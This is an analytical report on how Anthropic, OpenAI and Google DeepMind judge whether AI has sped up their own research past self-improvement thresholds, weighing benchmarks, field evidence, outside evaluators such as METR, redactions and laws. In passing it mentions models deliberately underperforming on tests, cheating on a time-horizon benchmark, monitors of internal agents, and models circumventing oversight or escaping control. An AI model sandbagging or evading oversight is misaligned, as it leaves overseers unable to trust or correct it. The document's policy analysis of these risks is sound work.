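Anthropic's position did not change at first. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, under a heading that accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers.

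The next day Anthropic filed a new version of its prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks before it sells shares to the public. Zinner compared it with the earlier versions. On October 26, Anthropic had warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

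Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* also reports the determination, which appeared before the analysis McCandlish had promised. On November 12, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, and the latest dated entry on its policy page was still the August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still assessing the data and that further reports would follow.

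Zinner points out that the system card and the filing can both be right, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. This is true, but it makes the system card a poor place to decide whether the threshold has been met by the acceleration route. The pace of progress depends on a series of models and the people who build them, so a statement that Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold doesn't settle whether Anthropic has.

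Because the policy uses the word "expect", Anthropic did not have to solve the statistical problem of showing that the true figure was 2 and not 1.9. It only had to show that it expected the pace to reach 2. If its pace is now 1.9 times the old one, a further rise of about 5% is enough. The policy also requires that even greater acceleration be likely if the trend continues, and a company that believes this at 1.9 is already close to expecting 2.

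By the same reasoning, Anthropic might have made the determination in August. The July policy already allowed it to rely on expectations, and a pace of 1.97 needed to rise by less than 2% to reach the threshold. Anthropic could answer that it didn't then expect the faster pace to last, or that it was less sure of AI's part in it. But it had already written that AI was a key factor in keeping progress fast. Between August and November, the way Anthropic applied its rule seems to have changed more than the evidence did.

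A company that waits for benchmark scores to show a faster trend will add its safeguards late. Acting on expected acceleration allows it to add them earlier, but the decision then depends on forecasts. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts of future models' scores among the material it could not discuss because of the redactions.

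In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. Besides the logs and security projects, its policy calls for it to examine its models' goals more systematically. The company also aims to find more ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. These programmes reward people for reporting such flaws.

### OpenAI: an intern and a mid-career engineer

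OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below the High threshold for self-improvement. It then announced its automated research intern in September, and in November 2026 it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold.

The intern was a research goal with its own measures of success, and reaching it did not by itself trigger any safeguards. An intern is less senior than the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition of High, but that definition is about impact, and an AI system can make up for lower skill with volume. If an engineer attempts one day-long task a day and succeeds 90% of the time, agents that succeed at 35% of such tasks would complete as many with 2.6 attempts a day. OpenAI's researchers were running far more agents than that by October. But someone still has to find the successful attempts, which takes time that a human assistant would save.

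Although OpenAI's surveys record opinions, they come closer to its definition of High than any benchmark does, because both the surveys and the definition concern researchers' work. The median answer on headcount puts the value of each researcher's agents at about two-thirds of a colleague. Whether that equals the help of a mid-career engineer depends on how much such an engineer would add to a researcher's output. Almost all the researchers preferred the newest internal model to an older one plus an engineer's help, which also favours a finding of High.

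This evidence would not support a finding of Critical. OpenAI's capability index shows progress far below the fivefold pace required for Critical. Researchers also credited people with most of the main ideas behind the latest models, which is hard to reconcile with AI being a superhuman research scientist.

OpenAI's Critical threshold would require the company to stop development, but its High threshold and Anthropic's threshold do not. The two positive determinations are therefore a poor guide to how either company would interpret ambiguous evidence if a positive determination required it to stop.

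### Google DeepMind: no significant acceleration

In October 2026, Google DeepMind concluded in the safety report released with Gemini 4 Argon that its research had not significantly accelerated and that the risk was low for now. Mowshowitz called the report "robust" in *AI #190*, before he had reviewed it in detail.

Google's evidence addressed both of its thresholds. Its evidence that the full automation threshold had not been reached included a survey of 12 senior staff, an even smaller sample than the 16 in Anthropic's February survey. But Google's conclusion is easier to accept than Anthropic's, because the staff's opinions agree with a test that Argon had not saturated and with records of what its agents did.

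For the acceleration threshold, Google gave most weight to the capability index, whose growth rate had risen to about 1.3 times the earlier rate, a statistically insignificant change. Google required evidence that progress had sped up and did not find enough. The data also did not rule out a substantial acceleration, which Google could have made the test instead.

Google has also never defined "substantially faster" numerically. If 1.3 times as fast is enough, its best estimate already meets the threshold, and only statistical uncertainty keeps Google from concluding that the threshold has been reached. The estimate is well short if Google requires 2 times, as Anthropic does. Without a number, readers can't tell how much more data Google would need or which result would change its conclusion.

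The index also could not yet measure how much Argon itself speeds up Google's research, because that effect will show up only in the scores of later models.

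## How should field evidence be weighed against benchmark results?

Like Google with Argon, a company usually has to decide on safeguards when it has benchmark results for the new model but field evidence mostly about older ones.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Field evidence is easiest to justify for an effect threshold, because no test of a model can measure a company's pace of progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the usual benchmarks test agents working alone, whereas companies may get more out of teams of people and agents. A company that looked only at what its agents could finish alone would have missed much of the speed-up that METR heard about at Anthropic.

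Field evidence is limited because a company can see how fast its models improved with AI's help, but not how fast they would have improved without it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace, so a growing AI share of the work need not mean that progress is about to accelerate sharply. These objections are mainly about what causes the pace of progress. A company can still measure that pace without knowing its cause, and then check the rival explanations one at a time, as METR did with training compute.

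Benchmark results come earlier than field evidence, are repeatable, and isolate the model. If a company gives two models the same tasks with the same tools, any difference in their scores comes from the models and not from the staff, chips or management.

No AI research threshold is defined by a benchmark score. Chan and colleagues note that rising scores can show that models are getting closer to automating research without showing how far away they still are. This objection applies much less to low scores, provided that the evaluators gave the model good tools and the model didn't deliberately underperform.

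| Result | Ability threshold | Effect threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low benchmark score | Strong evidence that the model is below it | Makes full automation unlikely, but AI may still be speeding people up |
| High benchmark score | Weak evidence that the model has reached it | Shows at most that a speed-up is possible |
| Faster progress, with good evidence that AI is the cause | Some evidence of ability, though people may have done the hardest parts | Can establish a crossing |
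| No faster progress | Weak evidence against ability, because adoption may be slow or compute scarce | Strong evidence against a crossing, if the measurement is precise |

The bottom row matters for security because little change in the pace of progress is a poor reason to leave a model's weights lightly guarded. Suppose a model could replace a company's whole research staff, but the company allows it on only 5% of projects and has already committed its chips to other work. The pace of progress would hardly change, but a thief who copied the weights and had spare chips would face neither limit.

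### How much progress happens before the evidence arrives

A capability index can show faster progress only after the company has done the research, used the results to train a model and tested that model. One such model isn't enough to establish a new rate of progress, so the company has to wait for several.

Counting this delay in months understates it when progress is speeding up. If the pace doubles, a six-month delay spans what used to be a year of progress, and if the pace increases fivefold, it spans two and a half years' worth. Rodriguez similarly argues that if each model helps to finish the next one sooner, less time remains to check that the new model is safe before it starts helping to develop its successor.

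*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, criticizes OpenAI's Critical threshold for relying on a lagging indicator: progress at five times the usual pace, sustained for several months. The post estimates that about three years of progress would accumulate before OpenAI had to act. If "several months" means six, the period of faster progress accounts for 30 months of that total.

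The estimate could easily be too low, because it allows for little progress while the pace is still climbing. Suppose the pace rises by the same percentage every month, reaches five times the old pace after a year, and stays there for six months. Measured at the old pace, the company makes about 2.5 years of progress during the climb and another 2.5 during the six-month wait, for a total of five. With a twofold threshold and the same wait, it would have to act after about 2.2 years of progress. Only about 0.6 years of that comes before the pace doubles and the rest comes during the wait, so a company that wants to act early has to shorten the wait as well as lower the threshold.

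OpenAI's framework also has an earlier indicator for its Critical threshold, a superhuman research-scientist agent, and reaching the High threshold should already have led to stronger security. But the framework doesn't specify a test for a superhuman agent. If the company can't agree on whether it has such an agent, it will end up waiting for the lagging indicator.

A defender of the fivefold threshold could reply that early signals cause false alarms, and the record partly supports this. Google's data centres were using a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve by May 2024, so a threshold set to respond to any AI-made improvement would have been crossed by then. The best scores on Epoch AI's index began rising faster in April 2024, apparently because of reasoning models, so a threshold based on the slope alone would have been triggered by a new training method rather than by automated research.

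Other early signals look better in hindsight. Anthropic's AI research tests had saturated by February 2026, about nine months before the company determined that it had met its threshold. That would have been a good time to strengthen security and start measuring the pace of progress carefully, though a poor reason to halt development. The fivefold threshold would have been less useful, because the pace METR measured at Anthropic, about 1.9 times the old one, was not close to triggering it.

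The May post would replace OpenAI's wording with a benchmark result, calling for a halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a working week in September 2026. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach two months around August 2027, about 11 months later. Moderate measurement errors don't matter much, because if the true horizon is twice as long, the date is only 3.6 months earlier. Larger errors can move the date by more than a year. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted cheating, and a range that wide moves the date by more than 16 months.

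Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, tries to limit both kinds of mistake. He wants to catch AI that could triple the pace of software progress, which includes better algorithms, data and tools but not extra chips. His warning sign is progress at twice the usual pace, with a company seeing three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI as a plausible cause. The long window makes it less likely that a lucky streak triggers the warning. If AI is highly likely to be the cause, he would accept one year's worth of progress in six months.

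Davidson's scheme allows a warning a year earlier if there is good evidence of the cause. That makes sense, but such evidence is hard to get quickly. Even after 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR was very uncertain about AI's share of the speed-up. Davidson also warns that if progress accelerates suddenly, little time will pass between a doubling and a tripling. He therefore adds a second warning sign, a test of whether AI can do many research tasks on its own.

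Field evidence does not always have to lag this far behind. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the work that goes into new models, so it can change before the models improve. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with full autonomy. Level 4 is work that Claude leads, which grew from under 1% of the measured work in February 2026 to 26% in August. In August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work, but Claude had full autonomy in none of the areas Anthropic measured.

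A rise that steep is a useful warning but a poor basis for predicting an exact date. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures would have Claude leading 90% of the work in late 2027. An S-shaped curve, common in technology adoption, would reach 90% in early 2027.

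### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule can combine several pieces of evidence. It starts from odds, so a 10% chance becomes odds of 1 to 9. Each finding then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the company has crossed the threshold divided by its probability if the company has not.

A hypothetical company initially estimates a 10% chance that AI has doubled the company's pace of progress, then learns four things. All the numbers in this example are invented.

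| Finding | Probability if crossed | Probability if not crossed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest model saturates a research benchmark | 100% | 90% | 1.1 |
| AI writes over 80% of merged code | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Staff report at least a fivefold productivity gain | 80% | 45% | 1.8 |
| The capability index rises about twice as fast as before | 60% | 15% | 4 |

Multiplying the four unrounded ratios gives 14.2. This raises the odds from 1:9 to about 1.6:1, a probability of 61%.

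That is too high, because the findings share causes. Capable coding agents in wide use will raise the code share and lead staff to report large gains, whether or not progress has doubled. Suppose every company that has crossed the threshold has such agents, as do half of those that have not. Suppose also that the chances of the first three findings are 100%, 90% and 80% at a company with good agents, and 80%, 10% and 10% at one without. These assumptions reproduce the first three rows of the table exactly. But together the three findings show little more than that the company has good agents, which is twice as likely if it has crossed the threshold. Their joint ratio is therefore about 2, while multiplying their separate ratios gives 3.6.

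The index is also correlated with the other findings, because it consists of benchmarks. Training on tasks that a program can grade raises the index and produces better coding agents. Suppose that, among companies that have not crossed, the index speeds up at 25% of those with good agents and at 5% of those without. The average is still 15%, as in the table. But we know that this company has good agents, so the relevant comparison is 60% against 25%, a ratio of 2.4. The four findings now multiply the odds by about 4.8, which gives a probability of 35%.

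For the same reason, a second index adds less evidence than it seems to. Todd could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's and Epoch's indices differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the high end. If both indices steepen, the result is less likely to depend on one choice of tests, but heavier training on tasks graded by programs could still have raised both.

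Evidence that rules out a rival cause can add more than another sign of strong agents. Suppose the company in the example checks its records and finds that its training compute grew no faster than before. This alone would be little evidence that AI had sped up its research, but it becomes useful together with the steeper index, which faster compute growth could otherwise explain. In the example, the index speeds up at 25% of uncrossed companies with good agents and at 60% of crossed ones. Suppose that leaving out companies whose compute growth also sped up reduces these figures to 10% and 45%. The ratio for the index then rises from 2.4 to 4.5, and the probability of a crossing rises from 35% to 50%.

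Chan and colleagues recommend combining measures because each can make up for the others' weaknesses, which works best when those weaknesses differ. Their suggestions include automatic records of how researchers spend their time, the number of researchers a company employs, and the share of its research budget that goes to computing power. Wordy code and enthusiasm for a new model wouldn't distort these measures much, though the budget share could also rise because chips had become more expensive.

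### What a mistake would cost

Whether 35% is enough to act on depends on the safeguard. Let *p* be the probability that the company has crossed the threshold, *c* the cost of a safeguard that turns out to be needless, and *m* the cost of missing a real crossing. If the company adds the safeguard, its expected loss from a mistake is (1 − *p*)*c*. If it doesn't, its expected loss is *pm*. Adding the safeguard is the better choice when

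p > c / (c + m)

Suppose that stronger security and complete logs of AI work would cost $100 million, and that missing a threshold crossing would cost $1.9 billion. The company should add them if the probability of a crossing is above about 5%, so an estimate of 35% is more than enough. A long pause in development that cost $4 billion would not be justified at any probability, because it would cost more than the loss it was meant to prevent. The same evidence can therefore justify better security and logs but not a pause.

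The cost *m* should include only the harm that the safeguard would prevent. If the logs and security would prevent half of the total harm, *m* falls to $950 million and the threshold for adding them rises to just under 10%.

The harm from a missed crossing and the harm from a pause are both hard to estimate. A missed crossing could lead to people losing control of an AI system, and any sum of money put on that is a guess. A pause also delays whatever good the next model would do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects incredible benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction, but also wants developers to be willing, or legally required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A company deciding alone has a further reason to set its bar too high, because it bears most of the burden of a safeguard while other people would bear most of the harm from a missed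 crossing.

OpenAI used a low bar when it assessed whether a model had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" and treated this as a reason to act. This standard makes sense when *m* is far larger than *c*. By the same standard, METR's results at Anthropic would be enough for a crossing by the acceleration route, because they did not rule out a doubling and AI was a plausible cause. Google DeepMind used the opposite standard in October, when it looked for significant evidence of acceleration.

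### Five decision rules

To compare ways of combining the two kinds of evidence, suppose again that the chance of a crossing is 10%, that the safeguard costs $100 million and that a missed crossing costs $1.9 billion. The error rates are also invented:

- A model passes the benchmark 98% of the time if the company has crossed the threshold, and 50% of the time if it has not.
- The field evidence that the company collects routinely points to a crossing in 70% of real cases, because some of it lags, and in 10% of the others.
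- A special investigation, with interviews and access to internal records, costs $10 million. It recognises 85% of real crossings and wrongly finds one in 10% of the other cases.

If the errors are unrelated, the rules perform as follows.

| The company adds the safeguard if | Crossings it misses | False alarms when it has not crossed | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes the benchmark | 2% | 50% | $49 million |
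| Routine field evidence points to a crossing | 30% | 10% | $66 million |
| Either of these happens | 0.6% | 55% | $51 million |
| Both of these happen | 31% | 5% | $64 million |
| The model passes the benchmark and an investigation then finds a crossing | 17% | 5% | $42 million |

A company that requires both kinds of evidence misses almost a third of crossings, because it has to wait for the slower kind. If it instead uses the benchmark to start an investigation, it misses about half as many with the same rate of false alarms, because it collects better field evidence rather than waiting for it to accumulate.

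At these costs, investigating has only a small advantage over acting on the benchmark alone. If the investigation recognised fewer than about 81% of crossings, the company would do better to add the safeguard as soon as a model passed the test. The advantage is much larger if the safeguard costs $500 million, because acting on the benchmark alone would cost $229 million on average, compared with $60 million for the investigation. A sensible company would therefore adopt its cheap safeguards as soon as it could no longer rule out a crossing, and investigate before adopting the expensive ones. The cheap safeguards would also protect it during the investigation, which took METR most of three months at Anthropic.

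Davidson suggests a stricter procedure for AI research. If a model passes his test but the company doubts that the model could speed up progress much, the company would pause and give a few employees access. It would then measure their productivity with a randomised trial and a survey. If the company decided to go on, it would review that decision every month for six months and set a new test that would trigger another pause.

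METR's experience suggests that such a trial would be difficult, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. A company could let the comparison group use its previous model instead. More developers would probably take part, and the result would show how much the new model adds, but not how much AI as a whole has sped up the work. The company would therefore still need to track its pace of progress.

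For an ability threshold, the best of these rules is a benchmark followed by a trial on real work. The benchmark quickly identifies models that are too weak to reach the threshold, and the trial has to last only long enough to show whether a stronger model can do the job. The company shouldn't also wait for its progress to speed up, because a model could have the ability for months before anyone made full use of it, and a thief could steal the model in the meantime.

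Decisions about an effect threshold have to be based on field evidence. A benchmark result can trigger an investigation but should not be the only trigger, because models that would fail a test of independent research may still double the pace of progress by helping people. The company has to measure its pace all the time, whatever its models score, and should investigate when either the pace or the benchmark gives it reason to. This rule produces too many false alarms to be used for imposing a costly safeguard, but it works well for deciding when to investigate. At $10 million per investigation, even a false-alarm rate of 55% would cost this company only about $5 million per decision.

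## Who can check the evidence?

Checking a company's pace of progress takes data that only the company has. Benchmark scores are easier to check, because anyone with access to a released model can run it on a public test or write a new test. An outsider would need the scores of three unreleased Anthropic models to confirm that the company's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The Indian Express notes that METR's report also mentions an unreleased model from 2022. Even the codenames Anthropic gave METR for these models differ from the ones its own staff use.

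The company can also choose the comparison, including the start date, the benchmarks and the models. Suppose progress is really 1.9 times as fast as before, and five reasonable analyses each have a standard error of 0.3. If their errors are independent, the lowest estimate will average about 1.55 and the highest about 2.25. The company could publish either one and describe its method honestly. Analyses of the same models share much of their error, so the real spread would be narrower, but a threshold of 2 could still fall inside it.

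Readers may also be unable to see the evidence behind a report that has no redactions. Anthropic's February risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on but, as METR pointed out, it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and a staff survey that the report only summarised.

### Reasons to seem fast and reasons to seem slow

A reputation for speed helps a company win customers, hire researchers and raise money. Tom's Hardware observed that Anthropic's figures on its own acceleration, such as the eightfold rise in merged code, were self-reported, unaudited and released days after the company filed to go public. Thresholds create the opposite incentive, because a company that declares it has crossed one takes on security projects, logging and outside reviews, and gives its critics a reason to demand a pause.

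A company can respond to both incentives without saying anything false, by choosing which measure to emphasise. In mid-2026 Anthropic reported eight times as much code per engineer, and in August it said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Both statements can be true, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less reassuring private version of the August report. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

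Anthropic does not always choose the convenient figure, and it volunteered that the eightfold increase overstates the real productivity gain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the whole industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports his case even when it causes trouble for his own company. Selling shares also puts pressure on a company to be accurate, because US securities law makes it liable for misleading investors in its prospectus. That may be why Anthropic disclosed its threshold determination in a prospectus before including it in any safety report.

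The sceptics have interests too. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, names two people who doubted METR's findings, one at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. It says the lack of rigour they complained of was largely due to Anthropic's redactions. Readers outside the companies can't settle the argument, because they haven't seen the evidence either.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

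METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are the fullest outside check of this kind so far. Besides the benchmark scores and the records of compute and agent spending, METR saw staff surveys broken down by team and code output figures for some research teams. According to METR's account, which thezvi quotes, the two employees it worked with most closely probably knew the most about measuring acceleration at Anthropic. They met METR often, collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback. METR could hardly have done the work in 11 weeks without them, but it relied on the company's own staff for part of its evidence. The interviews had a scope set in advance that excluded particularly sensitive topics.

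METR then wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It did all three. It disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

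In the statement printed by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the redactions were made partly for commercial sensitivity and partly because details of what drives the speed-up could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

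This argument is strong for some kinds of evidence and weak for others. If Anthropic revealed that a particular way of generating training data had doubled its gains from reinforcement learning, a rival could copy it within months. A more precise estimate of the acceleration would give a rival very little to copy, yet METR says the redactions also limited how it could communicate its more detailed estimates. Figures on the growth of compute for experiments fall in between, because they would help readers test whether AI caused the speed-up but would also help competitors plan their spending. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind.

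Redactions can leave the public's understanding of a risk largely intact. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it found five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. In November, METR could not reach the same conclusion, and wrote that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

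That reliance matters more because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in weighing the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it. Its honesty would have been enough if the records had plainly shown a doubling.

Ajeya Cotra had argued against this kind of reliance six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), giving her own views and not METR's. She accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she thinks evaluators should publish enough evidence for other scientists to make the difficult judgements themselves. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster AI than company employees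 do, could help set the standards. Readers could also spot an incompetent evaluator, or one too friendly to the company. Cotra thinks METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach came fairly close to this level of transparency. METR's assessment of Anthropic was much further from it.

Readers choosing between METR's figure and Toby Ord's 1.4 must therefore decide how much to trust METR. Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. METR is funded by donations, takes no payment for its evaluations and has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. But its work depends on AI companies for access and free use of models, and a company that dislikes its findings can decline to invite it back. One alternative to relying on METR, suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper and endorsed by thezvi, is for Congress to subpoena the material. Legislators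 could then read the evidence without Anthropic's rivals seeing it.

Anthropic has also tried using a model to check its reports. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of the August risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the check took 24 minutes. Claude judged the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had redacted all of one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment. Anthropic published the criticism. A model can search far more records than a visiting team can, so this is a useful way to find omissions. But it is weak as independent evidence, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and the report was about Claude models. Claude itself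 pointed out this conflict of interest.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began a longer arrangement with METR, separate from the 11-week assessment. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

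Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, on biological and chemical risks) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, though Anthropic can redact |
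| Third (METR) | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, not of anything non-public, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the categories include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. A good test will be whether Anthropic redacts figures on compute and training. It also calls these commercially sensitive, but readers would need them to judge an estimate of acceleration.

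A team that stays inside a company should also help with the problem of timing. It could agree on the measurements before the results are known, and watch AI's share of the work change from month to month. A visiting team has to reconstruct the period before its visit from whatever records the company kept.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but banks can't choose or dismiss their inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, which experts quoted by NDTV regard as a threat to independence. NDTV also reports that the two companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, but under that kind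 of pledge each company still decides whom to invite.

### OpenAI's missing evaluator

In May 2026 a critic of OpenAI's framework pointed out that self-improvement was the only risk category for which the GPT-5.5 system card named no outside evaluator. SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined biological risks. CAISI, its British counterpart and the security company Irregular had tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The evaluator Apollo had checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests. For self-improvement, the card gave only OpenAI's own judgement that the model was below the High threshold.

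METR's June assessment of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, covered its ability to automate AI research, the subject of OpenAI's Critical threshold. But METR had access only to the model and a questionnaire, far less than it saw at Anthropic.

OpenAI, along with Google, Meta and Anthropic, let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence for a joint report on the risk that AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR has also tested the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Neither project measured how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research.

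The effect on research still lacks an outside check. METR's assessment of acceleration covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI itself produced the agent success rates, staff surveys and capability index in its two reports on research acceleration. OpenAI has promised to bring in embedded evaluators. They could start with the automated classifier that judges whether agents have succeeded, because many of the published figures depend on it.

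### What the law requires for models used inside a company

Most rules on AI apply when a company releases a model, but a model can speed up research for months before that. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is an exception. As enacted in September 2025, it requires large developers to publish a framework covering catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers.

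The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it report to the EU's AI Office on their most capable models when those models go on the market. The report has to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. Regulators could learn a good deal about automated research from these reports, but usually only once the model is ready for release.

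Neither text requires a company to measure how fast its models are improving or to tell the public if that pace doubles. A company could report under SB 53 that it had found no catastrophic risk from internal use and leave out its rate of progress.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both sets of rules, shows how little those rules may capture. It applies to models released to the public and only "in some cases" to models used internally, where it addresses the risk of a model circumventing oversight. It treats self-improvement as part of the risk of losing control of a model and sets three tiers for that risk, all based on what a model can do, such as reliably completing complex software projects. It has no equivalent to the criterion of a fivefold pace of progress in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company maintains separately and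 can revise.

### A duty to report, and what to put in the reports

OpenAI wants the law to go further and require AI companies to track indicators of recursive self-improvement and report them publicly. It repeated this view in its November report on research acceleration. In its September report, OpenAI defended the idea on democratic grounds, arguing that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the companies and that information about specific risks and incidents is not enough for that.

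Under a legal duty to report, unlike a voluntary arrangement, a company can't stop publishing when the figures become awkward, and it doesn't put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing more than its rivals. But measures of AI go out of date faster than laws do. If a legislature had written a particular benchmark into law in 2025, companies might now be reporting scores too close to the maximum to show further progress.

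OpenAI wants to leave the measures to technical bodies. Its June 2026 proposal for a US federal law, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would have CAISI develop standards for independent assessments that give policymakers "ongoing visibility" into progress towards recursive self-improvement. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the standards could also cover human oversight of automated research.

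These proposals would give governments information but little new power to act on it. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and the international standards would not automatically lead to licensing or reviews before release. The June proposal would also override state laws on the same risks, presumably including SB 53's rules on internal use. Whether the public would gain overall depends on whether the federal reporting duty covers at least as much as those state laws.

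Shared definitions would make any such reports more useful. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work into Epoch AI's six phases of research, and Anthropic could do the same. The companies would also have to agree on how to weight the work, because OpenAI counts the tokens its agents produce in each phase, while Anthropic weights AI's share of the work by human working time. Two identical companies using these two methods would report very different figures for planning, which takes few tokens.

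If companies had to publish a fixed set of indicators on fixed dates, they would have less freedom to choose the most convenient analysis. A company that had to report the same five estimates every quarter couldn't publish only the lowest, and readers would notice if one disappeared. Publishing several of the measures Chan and colleagues suggest, such as records of how staff spend their time, would reveal little about how the models work. The indicators would have to change occasionally as old ones saturate. Companies could publish the old and new versions side by side for a while, so that readers don't mistake a change in method for a change in the pace of progress.

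Fixed indicators can still be wrong, and companies may try to influence them once safeguards depend on them. An outside evaluator could check many of them by sampling. Suppose a company's classifier labels 46% of 10,000 agent tasks as successful. The evaluator could draw 400 of the tasks at random, have qualified people judge the results, and estimate the true success rate to within about five percentage points. It could then publish both rates without describing the tasks, so rivals would learn nothing they could copy. Sampling works less well for the pace of progress, which depends on a handful of models. To check that, the evaluator would have to run the unreleased models itself, on tests the company had not seen.
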